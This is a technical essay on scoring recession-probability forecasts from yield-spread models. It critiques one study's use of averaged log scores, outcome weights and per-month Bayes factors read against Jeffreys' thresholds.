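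A logit with finite coefficients never gives a recession probability of exactly zero, because its S-shaped curve only approaches zero. Other methods can, as Michaillat's detection procedure did in early 2008. A common fix is to replace zeros with a tiny positive floor, but its size is arbitrary. With a floor of 0.001, one missed recession month lowers the total score by 6.9 points and the average over 295 months by 0.023. With a floor of $10^{-15}$, it lowers them by 34.5 and 0.117. The best and worst of the yield study's four models differ by only 0.034 at 12 months, so after a single such miss, the average score could depend more on the floor than on which yields the model uses.

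A better fix is to mix every forecast with a little of the base rate, the overall share of recession months. With 95% weight on the model and 5% on a base rate of 14%, a forecast of zero becomes 0.7%. The forecaster has to choose the weights before seeing the test outcomes, because otherwise the weights could be fitted to those outcomes.

### One set of coefficients or many

A model gives a probability only once its coefficients have values, and there are two ways to supply them. A plug-in forecast uses a single set of estimates, such as the values that maximise the likelihood. A posterior predictive forecast averages over all the plausible values. The weights in that average come from the posterior distribution, which combines what seemed plausible beforehand with what the training data show. If $\eta$ is the log odds of recession, the two forecasts are

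$$p_{\text{plug-in}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\hat\eta}}\qquad\qquad p_{\text{averaged}}=\int\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}\;\pi(\eta\mid\text{training data})\,d\eta$$

Take a month in which the estimated log odds are −4 and the posterior is a normal curve around that value with a standard deviation of 1.5. The plug-in forecast is 1.8%. Moving one standard deviation down lowers the probability to 0.4%, but moving one up raises it to 7.6%, so the average lies above the middle value. Averaging over the whole curve gives about 4.4%. (A common shortcut divides the log odds by $\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma^2/8}$ before converting them. Here it gives 5.1%, which is too high.)

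The averaged forecast scores about 0.89 points more than the plug-in forecast if a recession comes, and about 0.027 less if none does. Averaging therefore gives a higher expected score whenever the true chance of recession is above about 2.9%. It generally moves probabilities towards 50%, and moves them most where the coefficients are least certain.

Geweke and Amisano (2010), in *Comparing and evaluating Bayesian predictive distributions of asset returns*, use the predictive likelihood averaged over the posterior to compare five models of daily S&P 500 returns. They write that their predictive distributions "fully and coherently incorporate parameter uncertainty". Choi and colleagues call their score the log *posterior* predictive likelihood, but they fit their models with scikit-learn, a software library whose logistic regression returns one value for each coefficient. Their score is therefore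 the log likelihood of the test months at point estimates. One could read the L1 penalty as a prior belief that coefficients are near zero, but the fit would still return only the peak of the posterior.

Theory gives limited support to the idea that the distinction fades in large samples. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1984 result by Dawid, which shows that the ratio of the averaged forecasts' total log score to the plug-in forecasts' total tends to 1 as the data accumulate. But totals of −100 and −102 have a ratio close to 1, and their difference of two points still multiplies a Bayes factor by 7.4. Dawid's plug-in forecaster also re-estimates the coefficients after every observation, whereas the yield study's main test keeps the 1995 estimates until 2020.

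The plug-in approach probably hurts the larger models most. At three months, the logit with free coefficients has an extra coefficient for the level of short-term rates, and its 415 training months contain only five recessions from which to estimate it. Short-term rates were near zero in many test months, far from their training average, so any error in that coefficient had a large effect on the forecast. A full posterior would have been wide in those months and would have pulled the probabilities towards 50%. Choi and colleagues blame estimation error for the larger models' poor scores. If they are right, ignoring that error made the scores even worse, but measuring by how much would require refitting the models with a posterior.

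Even if averaging did improve the scores, that would be a reason to trust the forecasts, but not necessarily the posterior for the coefficients. Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to artificial data whose scatter varied, using a model that assumed constant scatter. The exact posterior put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. A deliberately widened version, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.99, got a higher test score because the extra width compensated for the wrong assumption about scatter. But the wider interval includes zero, so it leaves the sign of the slope uncertain.

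### Reading an average against the base rate

An average log score means little without knowing how common recessions were in the test months. The natural reference is the constant 14% forecast, which averages −0.342 on the main test period. It would average −0.323 with the final NBER dates, but a fair comparison requires scoring the constant and the model on the same outcomes. The right reference for the published figures is therefore −0.342.

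A constant forecast chosen with hindsight would hardly have done better. Forecasting 10.5% every month, the actual share of recession months in the test period, would have given an average log predictive likelihood of −0.336. To score much higher, a model has to distinguish months when recession is more likely from months when it is less likely.

The table compares the benchmark with a constant forecast in each of the study's three test periods. Each constant is the share of recession months in the training data for that test: 14% for the test starting in 1996, 12% for the test starting in 2006 and 13% for the test starting in 2016.

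| Horizon in months | Tested from 1996 | Tested from 2006 | Tested from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.367 | −0.450 | −0.286 |
| 6 | −0.342 | −0.461 | −0.248 |
| 9 | −0.289 | −0.416 | −0.191 |
| 12 | −0.258 | −0.333 | −0.186 |
| 15 | −0.248 | −0.279 | −0.202 |
| 18 | −0.256 | −0.272 | −0.237 |
| 21 | −0.276 | −0.293 | −0.258 |
| 24 | −0.299 | −0.322 | −0.271 |
| Constant forecast | −0.342 | −0.390 | −0.311 |

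In the main test, the three-month benchmark scores about 7.5 points lower in total than the constant. In the test starting in 2006, the benchmark does worse than the constant at three, six and nine months. In the test starting in 2016, it does better at every horizon, but those 55 months include only one recession, the pandemic recession.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of cases, and the table shows why. At 12 months, the benchmark's average score falls from −0.258 in the test starting in 1996 to −0.333 in the test starting in 2006, even though the later fit had ten more years of training data. Some of that fall comes from the change in test months, because recessions took up 13% of the later test period, which lowered the constant's score too.

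A skill score allows for this by measuring how far a model gets from the reference forecast towards a perfect one. A perfect log score is zero, so the formula is simply

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{model's average}}{\text{constant's average}}$$

In the main test, the benchmark's skill is −7% at three months, 24% at 12 months and 27%, its highest, at 15 months. In the test from 2006, the 12-month figure is about 15%, so the benchmark did do worse there, though by less than the raw averages suggest. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally not proper, so they are a poor basis for paying a forecaster. They are still useful for describing results, and dividing every model's score by the same constant can't change the ranking.

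The AUC measures how well a model ranks months by risk and ignores whether its probabilities were the right size, so comparing it with the log score helps to show what kind of mistake the model makes. In the test from 2006, the nine-month benchmark has an AUC of 0.715, well above chance, but its average log score of −0.416 is below the constant's −0.390. The spread carried information about which months were risky, but the fitted logit turned it into probabilities that were too extreme or badly centred. At three months the AUC is 0.478, so the ranking itself was no better than chance.

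### What extra weight on recession months does

Choi and colleagues gave recession months extra weight, in both the fit and the test score, because they worried that models trained mostly on expansions would predict recessions poorly. The plain log score already puts a lot of weight on recessions, because forecasts usually give rare outcomes a low probability, which makes the loss large when they occur. For the constant 14% forecast, recession months are about a tenth of the test period but account for 60% of the total loss.

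If $r$ is the share of recession months in the training data, each recession month gets a weight of $1/(2r)$ and each other month a weight of $1/[2(1-r)]$. With $r=0.14$ the weights are 3.57 and 0.58. The forecaster now does best on average by announcing

$$p^*=\frac{3.57\,q}{3.57\,q+0.58\,(1-q)}$$

where $q$ is still the true chance. For a true 5%, the best answer is 24%. For a true 14% it is 50%, and for a true 50% it is 86%. The weights multiply the odds by about 6.1, so an honest forecaster loses to one who exaggerates by the right amount.

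The same thing happens with any score that weights months by their outcome. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) give the general rule that the best forecast to announce is the true distribution multiplied by the weights and rescaled to sum to one. If only recession months count, the best forecast is always a 100% chance of recession. Lerch and colleagues connect this to the attention newspapers gave after the 2008 crisis to economists who had predicted it.

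Lerch and colleagues also simulated an "extremist" forecaster who had all the ideal forecaster's information but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. Over all cases, the extremist's average log loss (lower is better) was 5.90, against 1.22 for the ideal forecaster. When they kept only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, with 1.88 against 2.30.

Medical researchers have studied how such corrections affect fitted probabilities, since many diseases are also rare. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested three corrections in logistic regression: dropping common cases, repeating rare ones, and SMOTE, which creates artificial rare cases. According to the review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), all three made the rare outcome look far too likely and none raised the AUC. They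 improved the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but moving the warning threshold improved it just as much. The same review looked at 71 empirical studies that used SMOTE and found none that reported whether the probabilities were the right size. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) finds the same problem in models built from decision trees, where the probabilities get steadily worse as the rare cases are repeated more heavily.

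The yield study fits this pattern. At 12 months the benchmark's test AUC is 0.846 with or without the weights. The benchmark has only one predictor, so the weights change its probabilities but can't change how it ranks the months. They can change the ranking in the larger model on the same two yields, where the AUC falls from 0.836 to 0.832.

With a correct logit and plenty of data, the weights would change only the constant term, and a forecaster could recover the ordinary forecasts by dividing the odds by 6.1. In the yield study, the weights also change the slopes. The 12-month benchmark's coefficient rises from 1.258 to 1.513. At three months, the free coefficients on the ten-year and three-month yields become 0.642 and −1.175, so their sum, the effect of the level of rates, changes from −0.362 to −0.533. The weighted model therefore relies more heavily on the relationship that may have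 stopped holding after 1995.

These are the average weighted log scores that Choi and colleagues report for the main test period. The weights also changed which pairs of yields the algorithm selected, compared with the unweighted study. For forecasts 3 to 15 months ahead, it selected the twenty-year and three-month yields.

| Horizon in months | Benchmark | Selected pair, simple spread | Customary pair, free coefficients | Selected pair, free coefficients |
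|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.772 | −0.859 | −1.519 | −1.259 |
| 6 | −0.750 | −0.866 | −1.443 | −1.232 |
| 9 | −0.610 | −0.703 | −1.035 | −0.822 |
| 12 | −0.500 | −0.562 | −0.655 | −0.632 |
| 15 | −0.444 | −0.454 | −0.482 | −0.519 |
| 18 | −0.464 | −0.436 | −0.467 | −0.467 |
| 21 | −0.524 | −0.456 | −0.516 | −0.473 |
| 24 | −0.585 | −0.501 | −0.576 | −0.531 |

The reference forecast for this table is 50%, the best constant forecast under the training weights. It averages −0.62 on the test months as the study coded them and −0.60 with the final NBER dates. A constant forecast of 14%, the correct base rate, averages −0.82 and −0.75, so the weighted score ranks it well below the 50% forecast. These averages divide by the number of months. Dividing by the sum of the weights would give the 50% forecast −0.69. The benchmark does worse than the 50% forecast at three and six months and better from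 about nine months on, much as it did against the 14% forecast without weights.

Choi and colleagues conclude that their main findings still hold with the weights and that simple spreads beat free coefficients by even more. The table supports this at short horizons. At three months, the customary pair with free coefficients trails the benchmark by 0.75, compared with 0.09 without weights. This is probably because the model gave low recession probabilities when interest rates were low, which improved its score in the long expansions but lowered it in the recessions, and the weights count expansions less and recessions more. At 21 and 24 months, though, both models with free coefficients beat the benchmark. The selected pair's simple spread still does best at those horizons, but with weights it beats the benchmark only from 18 months on, instead of from 12.

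The table is a reasonable check on whether the models separate recessions from expansions, but it can't show which model gives better recession probabilities for the actual economy.

Lerch and colleagues describe several proper scoring rules that emphasise part of the range of outcomes, though in their simulations these generally did no better than the plain log score at detecting the better forecast. In response, *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues that they can help when a forecast is good in the region of interest and poor elsewhere. This disagreement matters little for recession forecasts. With full weight on recession and none on expansion, the censored likelihood score, one of the main proposals, reduces to the ordinary log score, and the conditional likelihood score, another proposal, gives every forecast zero.

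Someone who mainly fears missing a recession can keep the ordinary model's probabilities and set a lower threshold for acting on them. Apart from the change in slopes, a 50% threshold in the weighted model corresponds to a 14% threshold in the ordinary one.

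## Forming the empirical Bayes factor against the benchmark

The new model's log score minus the benchmark's, summed over the test months, is the logarithm of a Bayes factor. Choi and colleagues instead average these monthly differences and report the exponential of the average, which is much closer to 1, as their empirical Bayes factor.

### Multiplying the months together

Two invented forecasters, A and B, each give a recession probability for three months in a row.

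| Month | Outcome | A's forecast | B's forecast | Ratio of probabilities given to the outcome | Difference in log scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No recession | 10% | 20% | 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 | 0.118 |
| 2 | Recession | 30% | 20% | 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 | 0.405 |
| 3 | Recession | 60% | 30% | 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 | 0.693 |

A gave the whole sequence 1.125 × 1.5 × 2 = 3.375 times the probability that B gave it. This ratio is the total predictive Bayes factor. With even prior odds, it implies a 77% chance that A has the better model. The log differences sum to 1.216, and the exponential of 1.216 is also 3.375.

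Multiplying may look wrong, since recession months come in runs and are far from independent. But the probability of any sequence is the probability of the first outcome, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

$$p(y_{T+1},\dots,y_{T+n}\mid \text{data to }T)=\prod_{t=T+1}^{T+n}p(y_t\mid\text{data to }t-1)$$

Each term on the right is a forecast one month ahead by someone who knows every outcome so far. A's 60% for month 3 can reflect the fact that month 2 was a recession month, so the product already allows for the runs. Dividing one model's product by the other's and taking logarithms gives

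$$\ln B=\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+n}\left[\ln p_A(y_t\mid\text{data to }t-1)-\ln p_B(y_t\mid\text{data to }t-1)\right]$$

Pajor, Osiewalski and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian ex Post Evaluation of Recursive Multi-Step-Ahead Density Prediction*, give this derivation and credit the product form to Geweke and Amisano. They also show that the Bayes factor for the whole sample is the factor for the training months multiplied by the factor for the test months. Anyone who starts the test from even odds therefore sets aside any evidence from the training months.

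The derivation assumes one-month-ahead forecasts from models updated after each new outcome. The yield study's coefficients stay fixed after 1995, and its shortest horizon is three months. Pajor and colleagues warn that a sum of log scores at that horizon "has no direct Bayesian interpretation". The study's totals are therefore rough guides.

### The total and the per-month factor

The alternative is to average the differences before taking the exponential. With $n$ test months,

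$$\text{EBF}=\exp\left(\frac{\ln B}{n}\right)=B^{1/n}$$

The per-month factor for the two forecasters is the cube root of 3.375, or 1.5. In a typical month, A gave the outcome 1.5 times the probability that B did. If this continued for a year, the per-month factor would still be 1.5, but the factor for the whole year would be about 130.

The per-month factor measures the size of A's advantage, and a longer test only makes the estimate more precise. The total measures the strength of the evidence that A is better, and it grows with every month in which the advantage continues. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) explains that in very large samples, the model with the highest expected log score ends up with the highest posterior probability, even if its advantage is tiny.

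The total log Bayes factor can become very large. In *Scalable inference for a full multivariate stochastic volatility model* (2015), the best model with correlated factors beats the best one with uncorrelated factors by 385 points on the log scale, where each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

In *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models*, Amisano and Geweke (2012) report both kinds of number and label them differently. They forecast seven US economic series one quarter ahead for the 184 quarters from 1966 to 2011. A model that summarises many series with a few common factors beat a model built on economic theory by 13.17 points in total, which they report as a Bayes factor of 524,000. That is exp(13.17/184), or 1.07, per quarter.

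They also use the per-quarter form to compare averaging over the posterior with plugging in one set of parameters. Averaging raised the log score by a mean of 75.15 points across three models. They describe this as a 50.4% increase in the geometric average of the probabilities, since exp(75.15/184) is 1.504. The factor over all 184 quarters, exp(75.15), would have 33 digits.

A large total favours one model over another without showing that either is good. Amisano and Geweke found clear evidence against all three of their models, and an equal mixture of the three beat the best single model by 47 points.

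### Which one the yield study reports

Choi and colleagues define their EBF as the ratio of two models' predictive likelihoods, which could mean either number. Their published scores show that it is the per-month factor. At three months, the selected pair with free coefficients averages −0.459 and the benchmark −0.367:

$$\exp(-0.459+0.367)=0.912$$

At 24 months, the simple spread of the selected pair averages −0.273 and the benchmark −0.299:

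$$\exp(-0.273+0.299)=1.026$$

Both results are exactly as printed, and so are the other 22 factors for the three alternative models in the main test. Totals over the 295 test months would look nothing like these. The first would be about 1 in 600 billion and the second about 2,100. (The published scores have only three decimals, so the second could be anywhere from 1,600 to 2,900.)

The choice between a monthly average and a total affects the model weights that Choi and colleagues mention. If two models start out equally likely, a Bayes factor of $F$ gives the first a weight of $F/(1+F)$. They put the weight on the best alternative below 0.53 when training runs to 2005 or 2015, and conclude that the gain is at most marginal. But that is the weight after one typical month. With training to 2005, the best alternative beats the benchmark by 0.028 log points a month at the 24-month horizon. Over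 175 months this adds up to 4.9 log points, which gives a Bayes factor of about 134 and a weight of 0.99. That weight is too high because the forecasts overlap and there are few recessions, but the total should be corrected for these problems rather than divided by the number of months, which also removes real evidence.

(Their text gives 1.097 and 1.114 as the largest factors for these two splits. The published tables contain nothing above 1.029, so the text may date from an earlier version.)

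### Two meanings of "empirical Bayes factor"

Choi and colleagues don't explain the word "empirical". They probably use it because their factor comes from a forecasting record with fitted coefficients and needs no prior distribution. In statistics, "empirical Bayes" usually means that the analyst uses a prior estimated from the data.

Dudbridge (2023), in *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests*, uses the term in this second sense. A textbook Bayes factor can depend heavily on the width of the prior. One way to avoid this is the posterior Bayes factor, which uses the posterior from the data as the prior for the same data. Using the data twice overstates the evidence, and more so for models with more parameters.

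Dudbridge works out by how much, taking as the standard a prior learned from an independent repeat of the same experiment. In an ordinary normal model, the log likelihood is too high by half the number of parameters on average. The corrected factor subtracts this excess. Compared with the maximised log likelihood, each parameter then costs about 0.85 points in total. For a test of whether a single coefficient is zero, the factor against zero is

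$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\exp\left(\frac{z^2-1}{2}\right)$$

where $z$ is the estimate divided by its standard error. A result that just reaches the customary 5% significance level, with $z=1.96$, gives a factor of only 2.9.

The two meanings can give opposite answers about the same models. At three months, giving each yield its own coefficient raises the log likelihood of the training data, which run from 1961 to 1995, by 0.045 a month, or 18.7 points over 415 months. Subtracting 0.85 for the extra parameter leaves 17.8, so Dudbridge's factor, which measures fit to those data, would favour the larger model by about 50 million to one if the months were independent. The total factor over the test months, which measures how well the fitted model predicts later data, favours the benchmark by hundreds of billions to one.

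### Results by model and horizon

The table gives each model's per-month factor against the benchmark in the main test. The summed difference in log scores is in brackets and equals the average difference times 295.

| Horizon in months | Selected pair, simple spread | Customary pair, free coefficients | Selected pair, free coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.987 (−3.8) | 0.913 (−26.8) | 0.912 (−27.1) |
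| 6 | 0.989 (−3.2) | 0.929 (−21.8) | 0.931 (−20.9) |
| 9 | 1.000 (0) | 0.952 (−14.5) | 0.956 (−13.3) |
| 12 | 1.008 (+2.4) | 0.974 (−7.7) | 0.981 (−5.6) |
| 15 | 1.001 (+0.3) | 0.988 (−3.5) | 0.990 (−3.0) |
| 18 | 1.004 (+1.2) | 0.993 (−2.1) | 0.985 (−4.4) |
| 21 | 1.011 (+3.2) | 0.999 (−0.3) | 1.000 (0) |
| 24 | 1.026 (+7.7) | 1.002 (+0.6) | 1.016 (+4.7) |

The full machine-learning model, in the last column, does worse at every horizon than the simple difference of the same two yields. The harm from estimating the coefficients freely shrinks steadily as the horizon lengthens.

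Choosing a different pair makes much less difference. It makes forecasts slightly worse at three and six months, changes nothing at nine, where the selected pair is the customary one, and makes them slightly better at longer horizons. The largest gain, at 24 months, raises the typical probability given to the outcome from 74% to 76%.

Some of these gains disappear when the split changes. With training data to 2005, the selected pair's simple spread does worse than the benchmark at 12, 15 and 18 months, with factors of 0.965, 0.980 and 0.992. It beats the benchmark under all three splits only at 21 and 24 months, with factors of 1.011 to 1.014 and 1.026 to 1.029. At 24 months the algorithm also selected the same pair each time, the twenty-year and one-year yields. This is the study's best case for replacing the customary spread, although the three test periods overlap and all include the pandemic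 recession.

Choi and colleagues also repeated the comparison with an index of leading indicators in every model. This check also included the 30-year yield, and its training period began only in June 1982. No alternative had a factor above 1.013, and the factor for the selected pair with free coefficients fell to 0.797 at three months. In another check, which controlled for stock-market volatility and a measure of market liquidity, the largest factor was 1.069.

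Including the index made far more difference than any choice of yields. At three months, the customary spread has an average log predictive likelihood of −0.191 with the index and −0.367 without it, which is a factor of 1.19 per month and a total difference of about 52 points. The real gain could be smaller because the training periods differ and later revisions to the index may have helped. At 12 months, the spread did slightly better without the index.

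### Splitting the cost

Choi and colleagues use the factors to judge which of the machine-learning model's two changes, the new pair or the free coefficients, does more harm. They measure the harm from choosing a pair by the reciprocal of the factor for the selected pair's simple spread, and the harm from estimating coefficients by the reciprocal of the factor for the customary pair with free coefficients.

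At three months, these losses are 1/0.987 = 1.013 and 1/0.913 = 1.095. At 12 months they are 0.992 and 1.027, where a value below 1 is a gain. The loss from the coefficients is at least as large as the loss from the pair at every horizon, so Choi and colleagues attribute the poor forecasts mainly to coefficient estimation.

If the two changes worked independently, their log differences would add up to the machine-learning model's log difference. At 12 months they nearly do: the sum is 0.008 − 0.026 = −0.018, and the actual difference is −0.019. At three months the sum is −0.104 and the actual difference is −0.092, and at 24 months they are 0.028 and 0.016. Part of the discrepancy comes from the L1 penalty, which only the machine-learning model has. At nine months, where both free-coefficient models use the same yields, the one with shrunken coefficients scores 0.004 a month better.

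The split does attribute most of the loss in forecast performance to the free coefficients. But the second reciprocal includes all of the loss from giving each yield its own coefficient, and estimation error is only one possible cause.

### How much estimation error should cost

The customary pair at three months gives the cleanest test of this explanation, because the larger model contains the benchmark and neither model is fitted with a penalty. Adding the coefficient on the level of short-term rates gains 0.045 a month in training and loses 0.091 a month in the test.

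Standard theory says how much one superfluous parameter should cost. Let $\theta^*$ be its best value, $\hat\theta$ the estimate, and $I$ the information about it in one month. Close to the best value, the expected log score falls by $\tfrac12 I(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^2$ a month. With $n$ independent training months, the average squared error is $1/(nI)$, so the expected loss is

$$\frac12\,I\times\frac{1}{nI}=\frac{1}{2n}$$

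For 415 months this is 0.0012 a month, or about 0.36 points over the whole test. The actual loss was 26.8 points, about 75 times as much.

The training months are not independent, though. Recessions last for months and interest rates drift for years, so 415 months contain much less information than the formula assumes. If each year counted as one independent observation, there would be about 35 and the expected loss would be 0.014. An expected loss of 0.091 would require the equivalent of only five or six independent observations. That isn't absurd for a period with five recessions, but the formula is unreliable with so few observations.

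A second check doesn't require counting independent observations. *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models* (Hansen, 2010) studies how far estimated parameters outperform the true ones on the data used to fit them, together with how they perform relative to the true ones on new data. Close to the best value, both depend on the same squared error. So if the extra coefficient had only fitted noise, its expected loss per test month would about equal its gain per training month, which was 0.045. The actual loss was twice that. Chance could explain the difference, since the test period has only three recessions, but the comparison gives no evidence that ordinary overfitting is enough to explain the loss.

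The pattern across horizons is also hard to explain by estimation error alone.

| Horizon in months | Sum of the two coefficients | Gain per training month | Loss per test month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.362 | 0.045 | 0.091 |
| 6 | −0.332 | 0.032 | 0.074 |
| 9 | −0.264 | 0.018 | 0.049 |
| 12 | −0.179 | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| 15 | −0.110 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| 18 | −0.092 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| 21 | −0.072 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
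| 24 | −0.047 | 0.001 | −0.002 |

The larger model has one extra parameter at every horizon, so the textbook penalty is the same throughout. Yet the loss falls from 0.091 to zero as the estimated effect of the level of rates shrinks. At horizons from three to 18 months, the loss is two to three times the training gain. These results suggest that the loss comes from the level effect itself, although the eight rows are not independent evidence because they all use the same recessions.

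### Low interest rates as another explanation

The other candidate is the fall in interest rates after 1995. If both yields fall by five points, the spread stays the same and the benchmark's forecast doesn't change. In the larger model, with its three-month coefficients, the log odds of recession change by

$$0.407\times5-0.769\times5=-1.81$$

This cuts the odds to about a sixth. A 14% chance of recession becomes 2.6%.

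Two constant forecasts over the main test period illustrate what that would do to the score. Forecasting 14% every month averages −0.342, and forecasting 2.6% averages −0.407. The lower forecast scores slightly better in each of the 264 expansion months but much worse in each of the 31 recession months, so its average is 0.066 a month lower. The larger model actually scored 0.091 a month below the benchmark. The calculation is crude because rates were not five points lower throughout the test, and were much higher at the start of the 2001 recession than in 2020. Still, it gives a loss of roughly the right size, which the textbook penalty for one parameter does not.

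The AUCs also fit this explanation. At three months, the test AUC is 0.519 for the larger model and 0.521 for the benchmark, so their rankings of the months are almost equally poor. The larger model's much lower log score must therefore come mainly from the size of its probabilities. A long period of low rates would have this effect because it would lower the probabilities in both expansions and recessions.

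Refitting gives mixed but suggestive evidence. The loss from estimation error alone should be 22% smaller with training data to 2005 and 37% smaller with data to 2015, because there are more months. Instead, the loss at three months rises to 0.112 with data to 2005, then falls to 0.016 with data to 2015. By then, the years of near-zero rates have roughly halved the coefficient on the level of rates. However, the test months also change between these refits.

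Wright's opposite result, in favour of adding the level of rates, dates from early 2006, before rates had spent years near zero. Amisano and Geweke had a similar problem in the opposite direction. Their models were fitted to the calm interest rates of the 1950s and 1960s and forecast the large swings of the 1970s poorly.

The two explanations partly overlap. Amisano and Geweke describe postwar inflation and interest rates as dominated by a long build-up to the early 1980s and the disinflation that followed. Most of the training data's information about the level of rates therefore comes from a single rise and fall, which happened to include several recessions. A coefficient estimated from one such episode could be badly wrong even if the true relationship never changed. Doubling the distance between rates and their training average also roughly quadruples the forecast loss from an error in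 that coefficient. Low rates may have worsened the forecasts by magnifying an existing estimation error, by making a once-valid relationship obsolete, or both.

The published averages are not enough to settle this, but a forecaster with the data could test it in three ways. The first is to list the monthly score differences that sum to the log Bayes factor. If low rates caused the loss, the larger model should lose heavily in the low-rate recession months and gain a little in the low-rate expansion months. The second is to replace the level of short-term rates with its distance from its own average over the previous five or ten years. This would remove most of the long decline in rates, so the loss should largely disappear if the decline caused it. The third is to refit the models with a posterior, which should recover much of the lost score if Choi and colleagues are right about estimation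 error.

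## Reading the factor against Jeffreys' thresholds

Jeffreys (1935) complained in *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability* that researchers usually called a difference significant once it exceeded "a certain rather arbitrary multiple of the standard error". He wanted a criterion that followed from probability theory. His book *Theory of Probability* uses K, the odds on the null hypothesis after seeing the data, given that the null and the alternative were equally probable beforehand. A small K is evidence against the null.

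Jeffreys divides the Bayes factor K into grades, with boundaries at half powers of ten. Bayes factors for recession forecasts put the new model in the numerator and the benchmark in the denominator, the reverse of Jeffreys' K, so the table uses 1/K.

| Bayes factor for the alternative | Jeffreys' description |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Null hypothesis supported |
| 1 to 3.16 | Evidence against the null, "not worth more than a bare mention" |
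| 3.16 to 10 | Substantial |
| 10 to 31.6 | Strong |
| 31.6 to 100 | Very strong |
| Above 100 | Decisive |

Jeffreys didn't mean these grades to be precise. He wrote that K is "not a physical magnitude", and that getting it wrong by a factor of 3 would seldom affect what anyone did next. He thought odds of about 3 to 1 were hardly worth mentioning in support of a new discovery. He was strongly confident that a result with odds of 10 to 1 or more would survive further research.

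Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, give a widely cited version of Jeffreys' scale that merges "strong" and "very strong". They also offer their own scale, on which a factor of 3 to 20 is "positive", 20 to 150 is "strong" and anything higher is "very strong". These rounded cutoffs come from setting twice the natural logarithm of the factor, which is the scale of the usual likelihood-ratio tests, to 2, 6 and 10. Kass and Raftery describe such categories as a rough statement of scientific standards, which depend on the field. For example, they cite a proposal to require odds of 1,000 to 1 for forensic evidence alone to settle a criminal trial.

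### The grades are for totals

All these thresholds grade the evidence from a whole data set, so they apply to the total predictive Bayes factor, not the per-month factor.

In one of his examples, Jeffreys tested whether a chance is even, as with a fair coin, against the alternative that it could be anything from 0 to 1. Five heads in five tosses give a factor of 5.3 against the fair coin, six in six give 9.1, and ten in ten give 93. Jeffreys noted that samples of five or six can't reach a factor of 10 however extreme they are, and concluded that such small samples can tell us little.

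The average factor per toss is the tenth root of 93, or 1.57, which would put ten heads in a row in the bottom grade. A thousand heads in a row give a total factor with 299 digits, but the average per toss is still only 1.99. That average can never reach 2, and the bottom grade runs up to 3.16, so on this reading no number of heads would be worth more than a bare mention.

### Prior odds and fixed cut-offs

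Jeffreys' grades describe the strength of the evidence, but what someone should believe afterwards also depends on the prior odds. If someone starts at 35 to 1 against the new model, a Bayes factor of 10 in its favor moves the odds to 3.5 to 1 against, which gives the new model a probability of 22%.

Odds of 35 to 1 against are a reasonable starting point for the yield study. When earlier work has singled out one value of a parameter, Jeffreys gives that value half the prior probability. Applied to yield pairs, this rule would give the customary pair one half and divide the rest among the other 35, so that each began at 35 to 1 against relative to the customary pair. This lowers each alternative's starting log odds by 3.6 points to account for the search through 36 pairs. At the 24-month horizon, the training months alone can make up that deficit for the spread between the twenty-year and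 one-year yields. This spread fits them better than the customary one by 0.014 log points a month, or 5.8 in total, which would turn 35 to 1 against into roughly 9 to 1 in favour if the months were independent.

Some critics object to the fixed cut-offs, and others have doubts about the Bayes factor itself. Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance Part V* takes an experiment with a p-value of 0.045, just below the usual cut-off for publication, and a Bayes factor of only about 2. It asks why evidence of this strength should count as worth no more than a bare mention, and whether that label is open to debate. In *Someone asked* (2017), Andrew Gelman says he generally hates Bayes factors. Navarro (2023), in *A personal essay on Bayes factors*, has mixed feelings about them and complains that it is hard to make valid inferences without knowing what the inferences are supposed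 to be about. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder defend the Bayes factor as a useful and meaningful measure of evidence, a view one can accept without using the labels.

### How Choi and colleagues read their factors

Choi, Ge and colleagues (2021) rely on Jeffreys' labels to interpret the Bayes factors in *Predicting Recession Probabilities Using Term Spreads*, a preprint version of their yield study. The largest factor in their main test is 1.026, and they describe every factor as "much less than" the square root of ten. By Jeffreys' criterion, they conclude, the evidence that any alternative beats the benchmark is very weak.

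Choi and colleagues also write that the gains are not statistically significant, citing the size of the largest factor. They report no standard error or significance test for the difference in scores. In the abstract of the 2023 journal version, they again say that machine learning "does not significantly improve prediction".

If this reading were right, it would also apply to factors below 1. The lowest factor in the main test is 0.912, for the machine-learning model at three months. Its reciprocal is a factor of 1.096 in favour of the benchmark, which is also in the bottom grade. The evidence that free coefficients make forecasts worse would then be very weak too, yet Choi and colleagues treat it as solid enough to explain.

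### Why no forecast could have passed

A perfect forecaster would have a log score of zero. The benchmark's average score at three months is −0.367, so the largest possible per-month factor against it is

$$\exp(0-(-0.367))=\exp(0.367)=1.44$$

The ceiling is between 1.28 and 1.41 at the other horizons of the main test. The highest ceiling in the study's tables is 2.16, at three months in the check that gives recession months extra weight, where the benchmark averages −0.772. A forecaster who knew the date of every recession in advance would therefore have scored below 3.16 in every test. Under the published reading, that would be very weak evidence that the forecaster was better than the yield spread. The total factor for the same forecaster at three months would be about $10^{47}$.

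For a perfect forecaster to reach a Bayes factor of 3.16 per month, the benchmark's log predictive likelihood would have to average below −1.15. That is far worse than forecasting 50% every month, which averages −0.69, so the threshold is out of reach against any sensible benchmark.

The ceiling offers a better way to judge the size of a gain. At 24 months, the benchmark falls 0.299 a month short of the ceiling, and the best alternative closes 0.026 of that gap, or about 9%. At 12 months, the best alternative closes about 3%. These improvements are small, as Choi and colleagues say, but the evidence for a small improvement can still be strong if it lasts for many months.

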